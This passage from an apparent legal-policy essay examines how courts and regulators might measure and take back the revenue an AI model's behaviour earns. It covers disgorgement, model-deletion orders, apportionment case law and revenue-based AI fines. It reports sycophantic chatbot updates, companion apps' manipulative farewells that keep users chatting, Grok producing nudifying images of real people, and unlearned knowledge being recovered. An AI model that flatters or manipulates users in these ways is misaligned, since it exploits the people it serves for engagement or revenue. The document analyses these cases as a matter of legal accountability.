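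*Lehrman v. Lovo* came closer to a suit over a model's behavior. Two voice actors alleged that Lovo, a text-to-speech company, had copied their voices and sold the imitations. In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken let them pursue a claim under New York's law on the commercial use of a person's identity, but he dismissed their unjust enrichment claim because that law preempted it, as Li and Lee report. The unjust enrichment claim failed even though the facts were about as favorable as a plaintiff could expect, since the actors had a recognized legal interest and the product earned money from imitating them.

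Unjust enrichment claims have little room to succeed. A court may find no wrong if no law protects the claimant's interest, and it may require the claimant to use a specific law instead if one does. The claimant may still recover profits if that law provides for them, as federal copyright law does.

American courts disagree about whether unjust enrichment is a separate claim. California's supreme court allowed such a claim to proceed on its own in a 2015 insurance dispute. The same year, the Ninth Circuit described it as a claim for restitution based on an implied contract. Li and Lee note that courts in Commonwealth countries generally recognize it as independent, and that English law permits it alongside a copyright claim. Some of the obstacles are therefore specific to the United States.

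### Destroying the model instead

A regulator can also use a model deletion order to make a company destroy a model or algorithm that it built by unlawful means. These orders are often called algorithmic disgorgement, and the FTC has obtained several.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, it misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It used some users' photos to develop facial recognition technology, including for business customers. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos but paid no money.

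In March 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC said the companies had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

The Rite Aid settlement of December 2023 is closer to a case about model behavior. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC said the system wrongly flagged thousands of people, and that employees followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of others. False matches were more likely in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Rite Aid paid no fine, but it agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and any models derived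 from them.

All three companies agreed to the orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed them without consent. The orders appeal to the FTC partly because they regulate conduct, and *AMG* limited only the agency's power to obtain money.

Disgorgement takes what a behavior earned, but the loss from deletion depends on how expensive the model is to replace, which may have nothing to do with those earnings. Suppose a developer spends $500 million to train a model, and the model's flattery earns $2 million. Disgorgement would take the $2 million and leave the model, while deletion would destroy a $500 million asset and leave the developer with the $2 million. Deletion could put a small company with one model out of business, but it might cost a large company little if it already planned to retire the model.

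Deletion makes more sense when the unlawful gain is the model itself, as it was for Everalbum. It also suits Gordon-Tapiero's point about user data. A court may be unable to calculate what a child's chats contributed to a chatbot, but it can order the company to stop using a model trained on them. Garcia's complaint suggested such a remedy. But destroying a general-purpose model trained on trillions of words because of a small part of it would be extremely wasteful.

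### Removing one behavior

A developer can often stop a behavior without destroying the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, then restored an earlier version within days. This was easy because the change came from a recent update and OpenAI still had the old model. Developers can also delete a small add-on trained to imitate one person's face or voice, without changing the main model.

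When a behavior is part of the main model, the developer can block it with a filter or train the model to refuse, but both leave much of the underlying ability in place. Researchers have tried to remove the ability with machine unlearning, a set of techniques that alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned something. This doesn't always work. In 2024 Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous knowledge that models had supposedly unlearned, in one case by training a model on just ten unrelated examples.

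When a model runs on the developer's own servers, a good filter may be all a court needs to order. But users who have downloaded a model can undo changes made to it, and no order against the developer will reach their copies.

Flattery is harder to define than a face or a song. A model that never encourages anyone would be unpleasant and less useful, so a court would have to specify how much agreement is too much and how to test for it. Its order would also have to cover later versions of the model, because developers train models partly on users' ratings, and users tend to rate flattering answers highly.

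## Measuring the revenue that one behavior brings in

A court that orders a developer to give up what a behavior earned has to calculate the attributable gain:

attributable gain = (revenue with the behavior − revenue without it) − (cost with the behavior − cost without it)

The developer's accounts show its revenue and cost with the behavior, but someone has to estimate what both figures would have been without it.

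The estimate depends on what would have replaced the behavior. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) judges the harm of a companion app against two alternatives: no app, and a more responsibly designed app. Revenue can be measured against the same alternatives. Suppose an app's characters pressure users to stay when they try to leave. The app earns $50 million a year, and would earn $46 million if the characters said goodbye politely. The pressure brings in $4 million compared with the polite version, but the full $50 million compared with no app. If only the pressure is unlawful, the polite version is the right comparison, because the company could have sold it lawfully.

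There are four main ways to make the estimate. They get harder as the connection between the behavior and the customer's payment gets weaker.

### Metered tokens

When customers pay by the token, the developer can count the tokens a behavior adds and multiply by the price. Suppose a model ends every answer with a compliment and an offer of more help, 30 tokens in all, and software companies pay $10 per million output tokens. If the model gives them two billion answers a month, the extra text brings in $600,000 a month. If that text costs $200,000 to generate, the developer gains $400,000.

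This method requires the billing records and at least a sample of the model's answers. The developer always has the billing records, but some business customers don't let it keep their text. Only those customers can then say what the model wrote, and they have little reason to search their files for someone else's lawsuit.

The calculation also assumes that customers would have bought the same things without the compliments. A customer with a fixed budget may send fewer requests when each one costs more, in which case the compliments would add less than $600,000. The compliments might also persuade some customers to stay and annoy others into leaving, which wouldn't show up in a token count. In *Concord*, payment per prompt was enough for the judge to accept that Anthropic benefited at all, but a court would need to correct for these effects before awarding a sum.

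### A feature behind a paywall

If a company sells a feature separately, it can count the buyers. Something close to this happened in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. Users had been asking Grok to undress real women and children in photos. Over 24 hours, researcher Genevieve Oh counted roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour from Grok's account on X, or 85% of all the images it produced (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*).

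On January 9, Grok began telling X users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The British prime minister's spokesperson said this turned a feature that could make unlawful images into "a premium service." Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had altered, called it "a money grab." She had been paying $8 a month for her X subscription.

The paywall blocked less than the message suggested. People who didn't pay could still make images in the separate Grok app, according to TechSpot (2026). Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* (2026) cited The Verge's finding that free users could also edit images on X itself, though not by replying to Grok's account. On January 14, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people and described the paywall as an extra layer of protection, according to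 *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

Estimating what the paywall earned requires daily counts of new subscriptions and cancellations, which only X has. Suppose 150,000 people subscribed in the week after it began, up from 50,000 in a normal week. At $8 each, the extra 100,000 subscribers would bring in $800,000 a month, but that would be revenue from all image generation. Multiplying it by Oh's 85% wouldn't isolate the revenue from sexual images, because a few subscribers can each make thousands of images, while others subscribe to make things like birthday cards.

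X's later measures offer a way to separate the two. If they worked, subscribers could make undressing images between January 9 and 14 but not afterwards, so a sudden drop in new subscriptions, or many cancellations at the next renewal, would suggest how many people had paid for those images. The comparison would be rough because five days is short and the scandal was affecting subscriptions in other ways. It would also miss people who already subscribed. St. Clair told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her belonged to verified users before the paywall went up.

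### Experiments on users

A developer can run an experiment to estimate what it would earn without the behavior. It gives a randomly chosen group of users a model that lacks the behavior, leaves everyone else with the usual model, and compares what the two groups pay. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small number of users before releasing it in April 2025, and those users seemed to like it.

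Outside researchers can run experiments too, but usually without access to payment data. For example, De Freitas and colleagues studied six companion apps and found that the rate of manipulative farewells was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. Their overall figure of 37% is the average of these five. The sixth app, Flourish, is a mental health app that never used manipulative farewells, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

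They then had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot they had built to resemble a companion app. When participants said goodbye, the chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random: an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones copied from the real apps. Participants could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

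| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something left to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to abandon the chatbot | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people longest, more than twice as long as the plea, and didn't make them significantly more likely to say they would quit. The plea made many want to leave for good. So a company that tested its farewells for revenue would probably keep the hint and drop the plea. The hint is also the tactic users are least likely to complain about.

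The hint added 82 seconds to a conversation, but added time is not itself revenue. If an app shows one ad every two minutes and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views, those seconds are worth about a third of a cent, before subtracting the cost of generating the extra replies. If the app also sells subscriptions, losing one $10 payment would cancel out the ad revenue from about 2,900 such farewells. If it sells subscriptions and shows no ads, the extra messages only add to costs unless they affect whether the customer renews.

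The study can't show whether they do. The participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they had never used, and none of them had a subscription to cancel. The hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but someone who hears "one more thing" every night for a month may learn to ignore it. Only the companies can follow the same customers long enough to find out.

### What half a percentage point of retention is worth

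Suppose a developer has ten million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and nobody new joins. A certain behavior raises monthly retention from 95% to 95.5%. Everyone makes the first payment, and some people leave before each later one.

| | Without the behavior | With the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers making the 1st payment | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Subscribers making the 2nd payment | 9,500,000 | 9,550,000 |
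| Subscribers making the 12th payment | 5,688,000 | 6,026,000 |
| Average payments per original subscriber | 9.19 | 9.43 |
| Revenue from twelve payments | $1,838.6 million | $1,886.7 million |

If *r* is the monthly retention rate, the average number of payments is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*¹¹, which equals (1 − *r*¹²) / (1 − *r*). This is about 9.19 at 95% retention and about 9.43 at 95.5%. The difference of 0.24 payments is worth $4.81 per original subscriber. Across ten million people, the behavior adds about $48 million, or 2.6% of the company's revenue of $1.89 billion.

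An effect this small would not show up in the company's accounts, but a large developer could measure it fairly well with an experiment. With a million users in each group, a one-month experiment would typically put the added revenue between about $42 million and $54 million, assuming the effect on retention stayed the same all year. With 28,000 users in each group, the range would be roughly $14 million to $83 million. De Freitas and colleagues had about 200 people in each group, far too few to detect a change of half a percentage point.

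This partly supports Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's argument that gains are easier to measure than harms. Counting who renewed would be much easier than working out how much a year of flattery had harmed ten million people. But only the developer can run this experiment. A court or regulator could order it to, though that would mean deliberately exposing one group of users to a behavior that may harm them. It would usually be better to remove the behavior for a random group and leave everyone else's model unchanged during the test.

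### Sorting the usage logs

If no one ran an experiment, the developer's records of past conversations may be the only evidence left. Someone could use software to label every conversation in which the behavior occurred, then match the labels to customers' payments. The developer holds both the conversation and payment records, and privacy rules may limit how long it keeps them and who else can read them.

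Labeling errors are a serious problem when the behavior is rare. Suppose it occurs in 10,000 of a million conversations, and the software catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 59,000 conversations, and 49,500 of them would be mistakes. Human reviewers could check a sample and correct the total, at least for behaviors they can agree on, and they would agree much more often about song lyrics than about flattery.

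Even perfect labels would show only how often the behavior occurred. In the retention example, the behavior brings in $48 million. If it appeared in 4% of conversations, attributing 4% of revenue to it would give about $75 million. With different customers, the correct figure could be zero or $500 million at the same frequency.

A patent owner made a similar calculation in the Federal Circuit case *Finjan, Inc. v. Blue Coat Systems, Inc.* (2018). The security company Blue Coat ran a service that sorted web addresses into categories such as gambling and shopping. One component, which handled about 4% of requests, infringed Finjan's patent when it checked new pages for malicious code. Finjan multiplied the service's 75 million users by 4% and by $8 per user to get $24 million.

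The court rejected both steps. The component also did lawful work that customers valued, such as identifying gambling sites, so its share of traffic was "not a proxy for the incremental value" of the patented technology. The court also thought Finjan had "plucked" the $8 "from thin air." An estimate based on conversation labels would face the same objections, since a user may renew because of one flattering chat and skim many others.

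Comparing customers doesn't reliably show how much revenue flattery brings in either. People who receive more flattery may stay longer, but people who enjoy the product also chat more and so receive more flattery. Sony's evidence about heavy infringers failed against Cox for much the same reason. An analyst can compare users of similar age, spending and past use, but can't be sure the comparison accounts for everything that makes someone renew.

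### How courts divide mixed profits

Courts have long had to decide how much of a defendant's profit came from its wrongdoing, and much depends on which side has to prove it. Under section 504(b) of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 504), the copyright owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must then prove its deductible expenses and how much of the profit came from something other than the copied work, and it loses any profit it can't attribute to another source.

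However, the owner can't just submit the company's total sales. The commentary in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.36 Copyright—Damages—Defendant’s Profits*, defines gross revenue as revenue associated with the infringement. When the profit is indirect, the owner must first show that the infringement caused at least some of it. In *Mackie v. Rieser*, a symphony had used an artist's work on one page of a brochure. He couldn't recover any subscription income because he couldn't show how many subscriptions that page had produced. In *Frank Music v. MGM*, by contrast, the owners of songs used in a casino's stage show could claim part of the hotel and gambling profits if they could connect those profits to the show.

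A songwriter whose lyrics appear in a chatbot's answers would probably have the same trouble as the artist. But if she got past that first step, the developer would have to prove how much of its subscription income came from everything else the model does.

The classic case on dividing profits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corp.* (1940). MGM had negotiated to buy the film rights to a play, *Dishonored Lady*, for $30,000. The deal fell through, but MGM deliberately copied parts of the play in its film *Letty Lynton*. The film made a net profit of $587,604. The trial judge thought it would be unjust to give the playwrights more than 25% of that but felt bound by precedent to give them all of it.

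The appeals court reduced the playwrights' share of the profits to one fifth, or about $117,500, and the Supreme Court agreed. Cinemas had booked the film because of its star, often before it had a title, and MGM's experts attributed at most 5 to 12% of receipts to the play. The appeals judges allowed 20% because they wanted a figure "which by no possibility shall be too small." A "reasonable approximation" was enough. The justices also refused to increase the award to punish MGM for copying on purpose.

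Patent law has usually put more of the burden on the owner. In *Garretson v. Clark* (1884), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the patent covered an improved clamp for a mop head. The owner proved what the whole mop cost and what it sold for, but not how much of its value came from the clamp, so he got only nominal damages. Patent owners today usually claim their own losses or a reasonable royalty rather than the infringer's profits, but they still have to separate the value of the patented part from the value of the rest.

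The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, has recently become stricter about expert testimony on damages. In May 2025 it ruled 8–2 that a trial judge should have excluded a damages expert who relied on a critical fact that the evidence contradicted (Cleary Gottlieb, *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC*, 2025). Two months later, in another case, it set aside a $14 million award so that the trial court could examine an expert's apportionment under the new standard (Crouch, *Federal Circuit Extends EcoFactor Framework to Patent Damages Apportionment in Jiaxing Decision*, 2025).

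The copyright and patent rules could produce very different results from the same evidence. Suppose a court knows that unlawful flattery kept some subscribers from leaving, but nobody ran an experiment to find out how many. Under the copyright rule, that uncertainty counts against the developer, so a judge as generous as those in *Sheldon* might award 5% of the $1.89 billion, or about $94 million, before costs. The claimant might get nothing under the patent rule, which places the burden of uncertainty on them. With an experiment, a court could start from $48 million under either rule.

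Under the Restatement's general rule for restitution, the claimant must offer evidence for a reasonable approximation of the defendant's gain, and the defendant can then try to show that the true figure is lower. This seems a sensible rule for AI cases because the developer has nearly all the data. But it works only if the claimant can get enough of that data to make the first approximation, and a developer that fears such claims may stop measuring what its models' behaviors earn.

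### Behaviors that earn money together

Flattery may be worth more to a developer whose chatbot remembers its users, because a compliment on the novel someone described last week is more persuasive than a generic one. Suppose flattery alone would add $10 million to the developer's gain, memory alone $20 million, and the two together $60 million.

The developer would lose $40 million if it removed only the flattery and $50 million if it removed only the memory. Under the formula, these amounts are the two behaviors' attributable gains. They add up to $90 million, but the developer gained only $60 million.

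The Shapley value, introduced by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953, is a way to divide such a sum without counting any of it twice. It averages what each behavior adds over every order in which the developer could have introduced them:

- Flattery adds $10 million if it comes first and $40 million if it comes second, so its share is $25 million.
- Memory adds $20 million if it comes first and $50 million if it comes second, so its share is $35 million.

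The shares add up to $60 million. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), which proposes using this method to share AI revenue among copyright owners, explains that no other method satisfies the same four conditions. The method distributes the whole sum, gives equal shares to equal contributors, and gives nothing to those who add nothing. The fourth condition is that when value comes from two sources, each contributor's share of the total equals the sum of its shares from each source.

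Those conditions work well for dividing money among partners, but not for a court trying to take away the profit from one unlawful behavior. If flattery is unlawful and memory is fine, the developer gains $40 million by keeping the flattery. An order to pay flattery's Shapley share of $25 million would leave the developer $15 million better off than if it had obeyed the law, so the court would have to use the full $40 million. In *Sheldon*, the Supreme Court quoted a similar rule from an older patent case, that an infringer owes the advantage it got from the invention over "other means then open to the public." Here the lawful alternative is a chatbot with memory and no flattery.

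The Shapley value is more useful if both behaviors are unlawful and different groups of victims sue over them. Without it, one group could claim $40 million and the other $50 million, and the court would need some way to fit both claims within $60 million.

The method also requires a lot of data. With two behaviors, the developer has to know what it would earn from four versions of the model, with neither behavior, with each one alone, and with both. With 20 behaviors, there are more than a million versions. Analysts can estimate each behavior's share of revenue from a sample of them, but each version still needs enough users to reveal small differences in revenue. A court would probably do better to test the behavior in dispute and keep the rest of the model unchanged.

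### Developers that lose money

A developer can lose billions of dollars a year and still profit from a behavior. In the retention example, the extra $48 million comes from about 2.4 million additional monthly payments. If each subscriber costs $8 a month to serve, those extra months cost about $19 million, so the behavior earned the company about $29 million. If the company lost $1 billion that year, it would have lost about $1.029 billion without the behavior.

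*Liu* limits SEC disgorgement to net profits, and the better reading is that this means the net profit from the wrong, not from the whole company. A defendant that loses money overall might argue that it has no profit to give up, but a thief who steals $1,000 and loses $5,000 on an honest restaurant still has $1,000 that isn't his. The Ninth Circuit's commentary mentions a related decision, *Three Boys Music v. Bolton*, in which innocent infringers could deduct taxes they had actually paid on the infringing profits, but nothing for accumulated business losses, which had no "concrete financial impact." That was a narrow ruling about taxes, but it suggests that a company's old losses don't automatically cancel out a new gain.

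Research costs are harder to classify when they pay for the behavior itself. If a developer spent $2 million on making its model more flattering, the formula subtracts that amount, but a court might treat the spending as part of the wrongdoing and refuse to deduct it.

Overall profit can't be used to estimate what one behavior earned if the AI developer loses money. *The Best Welfare Point* (Sher, 2017) proposes that a wrongdoer pay the victim's losses plus half of any extra profit. Where that profit is hard to determine, Sher would let courts estimate it from the company's net profit margin. A company that loses money has a negative margin, so the estimate would add nothing to the payment, however much the behavior earned.

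Sometimes the behavior loses money. If each subscriber cost $25 a month to serve, the developer would lose $5 on every extra $20 payment, and the same rise in retention would bring in $48 million of revenue but produce a loss of about $12 million. The developer also loses money when free users who see no ads chat longer because of the model's messages begging them to stay. A developer may accept such losses to gain market share or attract investors, in which case the current year's accounts would show no gain for a gain-based rule to take.

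### Gains that haven't become revenue yet

Some of that future gain is measurable without guessing at the company's share price. Suppose the developer in the retention example stops the behavior after a year. It still has about 351,000 more subscribers than it would have had without the behavior. If they leave at the ordinary rate of 5% a month, they will pay another $141 million before they have all left, nearly three times what the behavior earned in the first year. That estimate may be too high, because people who stayed only for the flattery will probably leave faster once it stops. The developer could check by tracking how quickly they cancel.

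A court could therefore add a reasonable forecast of payments from these subscribers to the first year's gain. It would have a weaker basis for including a general increase in the company's value. In *Polar Bear Productions v. Timex*, the Ninth Circuit upheld an award of profits based on an expert's sales figures but rejected an award for the increased prestige of the watchmaker's brand. An AI company's reputation for having the friendliest chatbot would be at least as hard to price.

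The value of training data is even harder to measure. If a behavior makes people talk more, a developer could measure the value of the extra text directly by training the next model twice, with and without the additional conversations, and comparing what each version earns. For a large model, this would often cost more than the data could be worth. Training small models would be cheaper, but a difference between small models may not predict what customers would pay for a large one.

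Researchers have proposed using Shapley values to credit those who supply training data. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) describes two obstacles: the calculations are extremely demanding for large datasets, and outsiders have no access to the data or training of the biggest models. *AME* (2026), another proposal for dividing value among contributors, scores them partly by how closely an output matches their style and concepts. Such a score might help divide a known sum among artists, but a court can't use it to determine how large that sum should be.

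For some behaviors, the data may be worth very little. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell. In about three quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave.

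## Fines and safety duties set by revenue

Regulators in other fields often set fines without working out exactly what a violation earned. Some start from sales of the product involved, and others use a multiple of what the company gained or saved by not complying. AI laws mostly use a cruder measure, the entire company's revenue.

### A percentage of the product's sales

The European Commission fines companies that break EU competition law, for example by joining a cartel to fix prices. According to its *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021), the Commission takes up to 30% of the company's annual sales of the product involved, depending on how serious the violation was, and multiplies that amount by the number of years the violation lasted. Cartel members also pay an "entry fee" of 15 to 25% of one year's sales of the product. The total fine can't exceed 10% of the company's revenue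 from everything it sells.

Suppose a glassmaker sells €100 million of window glass a year and takes part in a price-fixing cartel for three years. If the Commission uses 20% for both parts, the fine is €60 million for the three years plus a €20 million entry fee. But if the company's total turnover is €500 million, the cap reduces the fine from €80 million to €50 million.

The entry fee makes even a short cartel expensive. A similar fee could be useful for AI, because developers can introduce and withdraw a behavior quickly. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o lasted only days, so if it had been illegal, a fine based on duration alone would have been close to nothing.

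Because the formula uses sales instead of profits, it also works for companies that lose money. Under the Commission's 2006 guidelines, a company can't get a lower fine just because it is losing money. It has to show that paying would destroy its business. The Commission should also consider raising a fine above the company's illegal gain when it can estimate that gain.

The guidelines count sales to which the violation "directly or indirectly" relates, and companies have disputed what that covers. *Team Relocations NV v European Commission* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2013) concerned a cartel of moving companies in Belgium that fixed prices and gave customers fake competing quotes so that the chosen company would win the job. Team Relocations wanted the Commission to leave out moves that private individuals had paid for, because the Commission hadn't proved that the company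 had arranged illegal commissions on those jobs.

The court refused. Sales outside the scope of the cartel don't count, but within that scope the Commission doesn't have to prove that the cartel affected each sale. A narrower rule would lower the fine for a company that had left little evidence, which the court called a "reward for being secretive."

The glassmaker Pilkington later lost a similar argument over sales in a car-glass cartel. Leaving out the disputed sales would have reduced its fine by €49 million, according to *The Pilkington judgment* (2017). In another glass case, the Commission had ignored sales between divisions of the same company. The court held that this unfairly favored companies that use their own glass and reduced the fine of a competitor, Guardian, by 30%, according to Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice reduces Guardian's fine by 30%*.

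If both points applied to AI, a developer couldn't shrink its fine by failing to record which conversations contained the illegal behavior. And a company that builds its model into its own search engine or office software couldn't claim to have no related sales just because it doesn't sell the model to anyone else.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, takes the gain and the punishment separately. The FCA's *The five steps for penalties imposed on firms* (2013) sets out the method:

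1. The firm gives up the profit it made or the loss it avoided, usually with interest, where the FCA can put a figure on it.
2. The FCA adds 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the firm's revenue from the products or business areas involved, depending on how serious the breach was.
3. It raises or lowers this second amount for conduct such as cooperating or ignoring earlier warnings.
4. It can increase the penalty if the result is too small to deter the firm or others.
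5. A firm that settles gets a discount, but not on the profit it has to give up.

If a firm's entire business model depends on breaking the rules, the FCA tries to take everything the firm earned from that business. An AI equivalent would be an app that makes only sexual images of real people.

Even here, regulators and firms argue about what counts as the gain. In one case the FCA wanted a firm to give up all the commission it had received, although the firm had passed 80% to a broker. According to the barristers' chambers QEB Hollis Whiteman, the tribunal said taking the full amount would add to the punishment imposed by the later steps. A companion app that pays 30% of its subscription income to an app store could make the same argument.

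### A multiple of the gain

Australia comes closer to basing fines on attributable gain. For most breaches of its competition and consumer laws, the maximum penalty for a company is the greater of a fixed amount and three times the benefit "reasonably attributable" to the breach. If the court can't determine the benefit, it instead uses 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach, according to the ACCC, the country's competition and consumer regulator. The fixed amount doubled to A$100 million for conduct from March 28, 2026, according to the ACCC's penalty guidelines.

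These figures are maximums, and a judge can order much less. But under the fallback, a company can't lower its maximum penalty by making the gain impossible to calculate. For a company with large sales and a small gain, the fallback maximum is much higher than one based on the gain.

US criminal law has a similar rule. A company convicted of a felony normally faces a fine of up to $500,000, unless the law on that crime sets a higher maximum. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3571(d), a court can instead fine it up to twice the gross gain from the crime or twice the gross loss to others, whichever is greater. The word "gross" suggests that the company can't first deduct expenses that it could deduct under disgorgement.

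The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2024) warns prosecutors that, since a 2012 Supreme Court decision, a jury must find the gain or loss beyond a reasonable doubt before a judge can use it to exceed the ordinary maximum fine. A jury could find the gain from a paid feature using the seller's records. The gain from flattery in a flat-rate subscription would be much harder to prove, although a good experiment might help. In the earlier retention example, prosecutors could ask the jury to find a gain of at least $42 million, the low end of the experiment's range.

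The judge can also decline to use the rule if it would "unduly complicate or prolong the sentencing process." A dispute over how much a chatbot's flattery, as opposed to its memory, led a user to renew a subscription seems likely to do both. And the rule applies only to crimes, while many of the chatbot behaviors that worry people aren't even civil violations.

### Money saved by not complying

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) settles a case with a polluter, it usually tries to recover the economic benefit the polluter gained by delaying or avoiding compliance, which it estimates with a computer model called BEN. It then adds an amount for the seriousness of the violation.

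Suppose a factory waited three years to install a required $1 million water filter. It had the use of that $1 million in the meantime, which at 8% a year is worth about $260,000. If the filter would also have cost $100,000 a year to run, the factory saved another $325,000, including interest. Its total benefit is about $585,000, before the model adjusts for taxes and inflation.

This would suit some AI safety duties well. Suppose a law requires a developer to spend $10 million a year on outside testing, and the developer skips two years. It has saved $20 million, or $20.8 million with a year's interest on the first payment. A regulator can ask testing companies what they charge, and it doesn't need to know why anyone subscribed to the chatbot.

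But a missing safeguard can also bring in customers, and EPA's standard calculation leaves out those extra sales. In the earlier example of a missing filter, the method would recover the $1 million saved but not the $3 million from customers the filter would have driven away. The method is better suited to skipped precautions than to cases where customers pay for the harmful behavior itself.

### AI laws that measure the company

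The EU's AI Act has the largest fines of any major AI law. A developer that breaks the Act's obligations for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. The €15 million maximum applies only to developers with less than €500 million in turnover.

The ceiling depends on a developer's revenue from everything it sells. Meta's would be about $6 billion based on its 2025 revenue, almost all of which came from advertising. OpenAI's would be about $1.5 billion based on its current annualized revenue. If both companies' models broke the same rule in the same way, Meta could owe four times as much even if it had earned less from its model.

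Some of the Act's rules do target specific behaviors. It bans certain practices, including manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, with fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million. Some companion apps' farewell messages might fall under this ban if they caused enough harm. When authorities set a fine for a banned practice, they must consider the financial benefit the company gained from it. Revenue from a behavior can therefore influence the fine, but the Act has no formula for calculating the fine from that revenue.

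California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers with high revenue. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in gross revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage, according to the text at Counsel Stack.

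The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, whatever the company earns. A developer that promised $10 million of outside testing a year in its framework and skipped it for two years would save about $20 million. A court would have to find more than 20 separate violations for the penalties to exceed that. Meta staff similarly compared likely fines with revenue when they considered scam ads.

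New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is now very similar to California's law. The version the legislature first passed identified large developers by their spending on computing and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. After negotiations with the governor, the state adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

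A threshold based on total revenue is easy to check, and it spares small companies the cost of compliance. It also makes some sense for catastrophic risks, since a model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if nobody pays for that ability. But it's a poor guide to which behaviors need attention. The threshold covers a company that earns $600 million, none of it from anything harmful, but not one that earns $400 million from manipulating lonely people.

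### Duties that begin when a product makes money

Some EU rules depend on whether a developer makes money at all. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, including software and AI. But it doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

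Charging for software is a sign of commercial activity. Collecting personal data can be another, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Being free would therefore not protect a chatbot from a company that shows ads or trains on users' conversations. If a company builds a hobbyist's free model into a product it sells, the company can be liable for defects in that model, although the hobbyist isn't.

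The AI Act has a similar exemption. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source license doesn't have to prepare some of the technical documents the Act otherwise requires. It loses the exemption if it monetizes the model, for example by charging for access or for technical support tied to it. Posting the model on a public website doesn't by itself count as monetization.

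Suppose a university group releases an open model for anyone to download. A year later it starts selling a support package to hospitals for $50,000 a year. The model's behavior hasn't changed, and the support may make it safer, but the group now has to write the documents. It would have the same obligation if it sold $50 million of support.

These rules are much easier to apply than a test based on attributable revenue, because a regulator only has to find out whether money or data changed hands. But they are also much less informative, because monetizing a harmless part of a model brings the same duties as monetizing its worst behavior. The exemption also doesn't cover the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, so monetization changes little for the biggest developers.

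### Revenue in the proposed liability laws

Several recent bills would make it easier to sue AI developers, but revenue plays almost no part in them. The *AI LEAD Act*, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care in designing its system or warning about it, if it broke an express warranty, or if it sold a defective and unreasonably dangerous system. In each case, the claimant would have to show that the failure, breach or defect caused harm.

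The bill defines harm unusually broadly, including emotional distress and a "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person," which might cover manipulative farewells. But it wouldn't matter whether the developer made money from them. The US attorney general could seek civil penalties, though the bill doesn't set an amount or a formula.

Claimants could seek "damages, restitution, or other compensation on behalf of individuals," and the word "restitution" might allow a gain-based claim. Restitution can mean giving up a gain, but next to "other compensation" it more naturally means paying victims back. State attorneys general could also ask for any other relief they consider appropriate, which might include disgorgement if a court agreed.

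The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, has written model bills for state legislatures. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make developers strictly liable for disasters their models cause, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, regardless of revenue. Civil penalties could reach $5 million per violation, with no cap if the disaster disrupted critical infrastructure.

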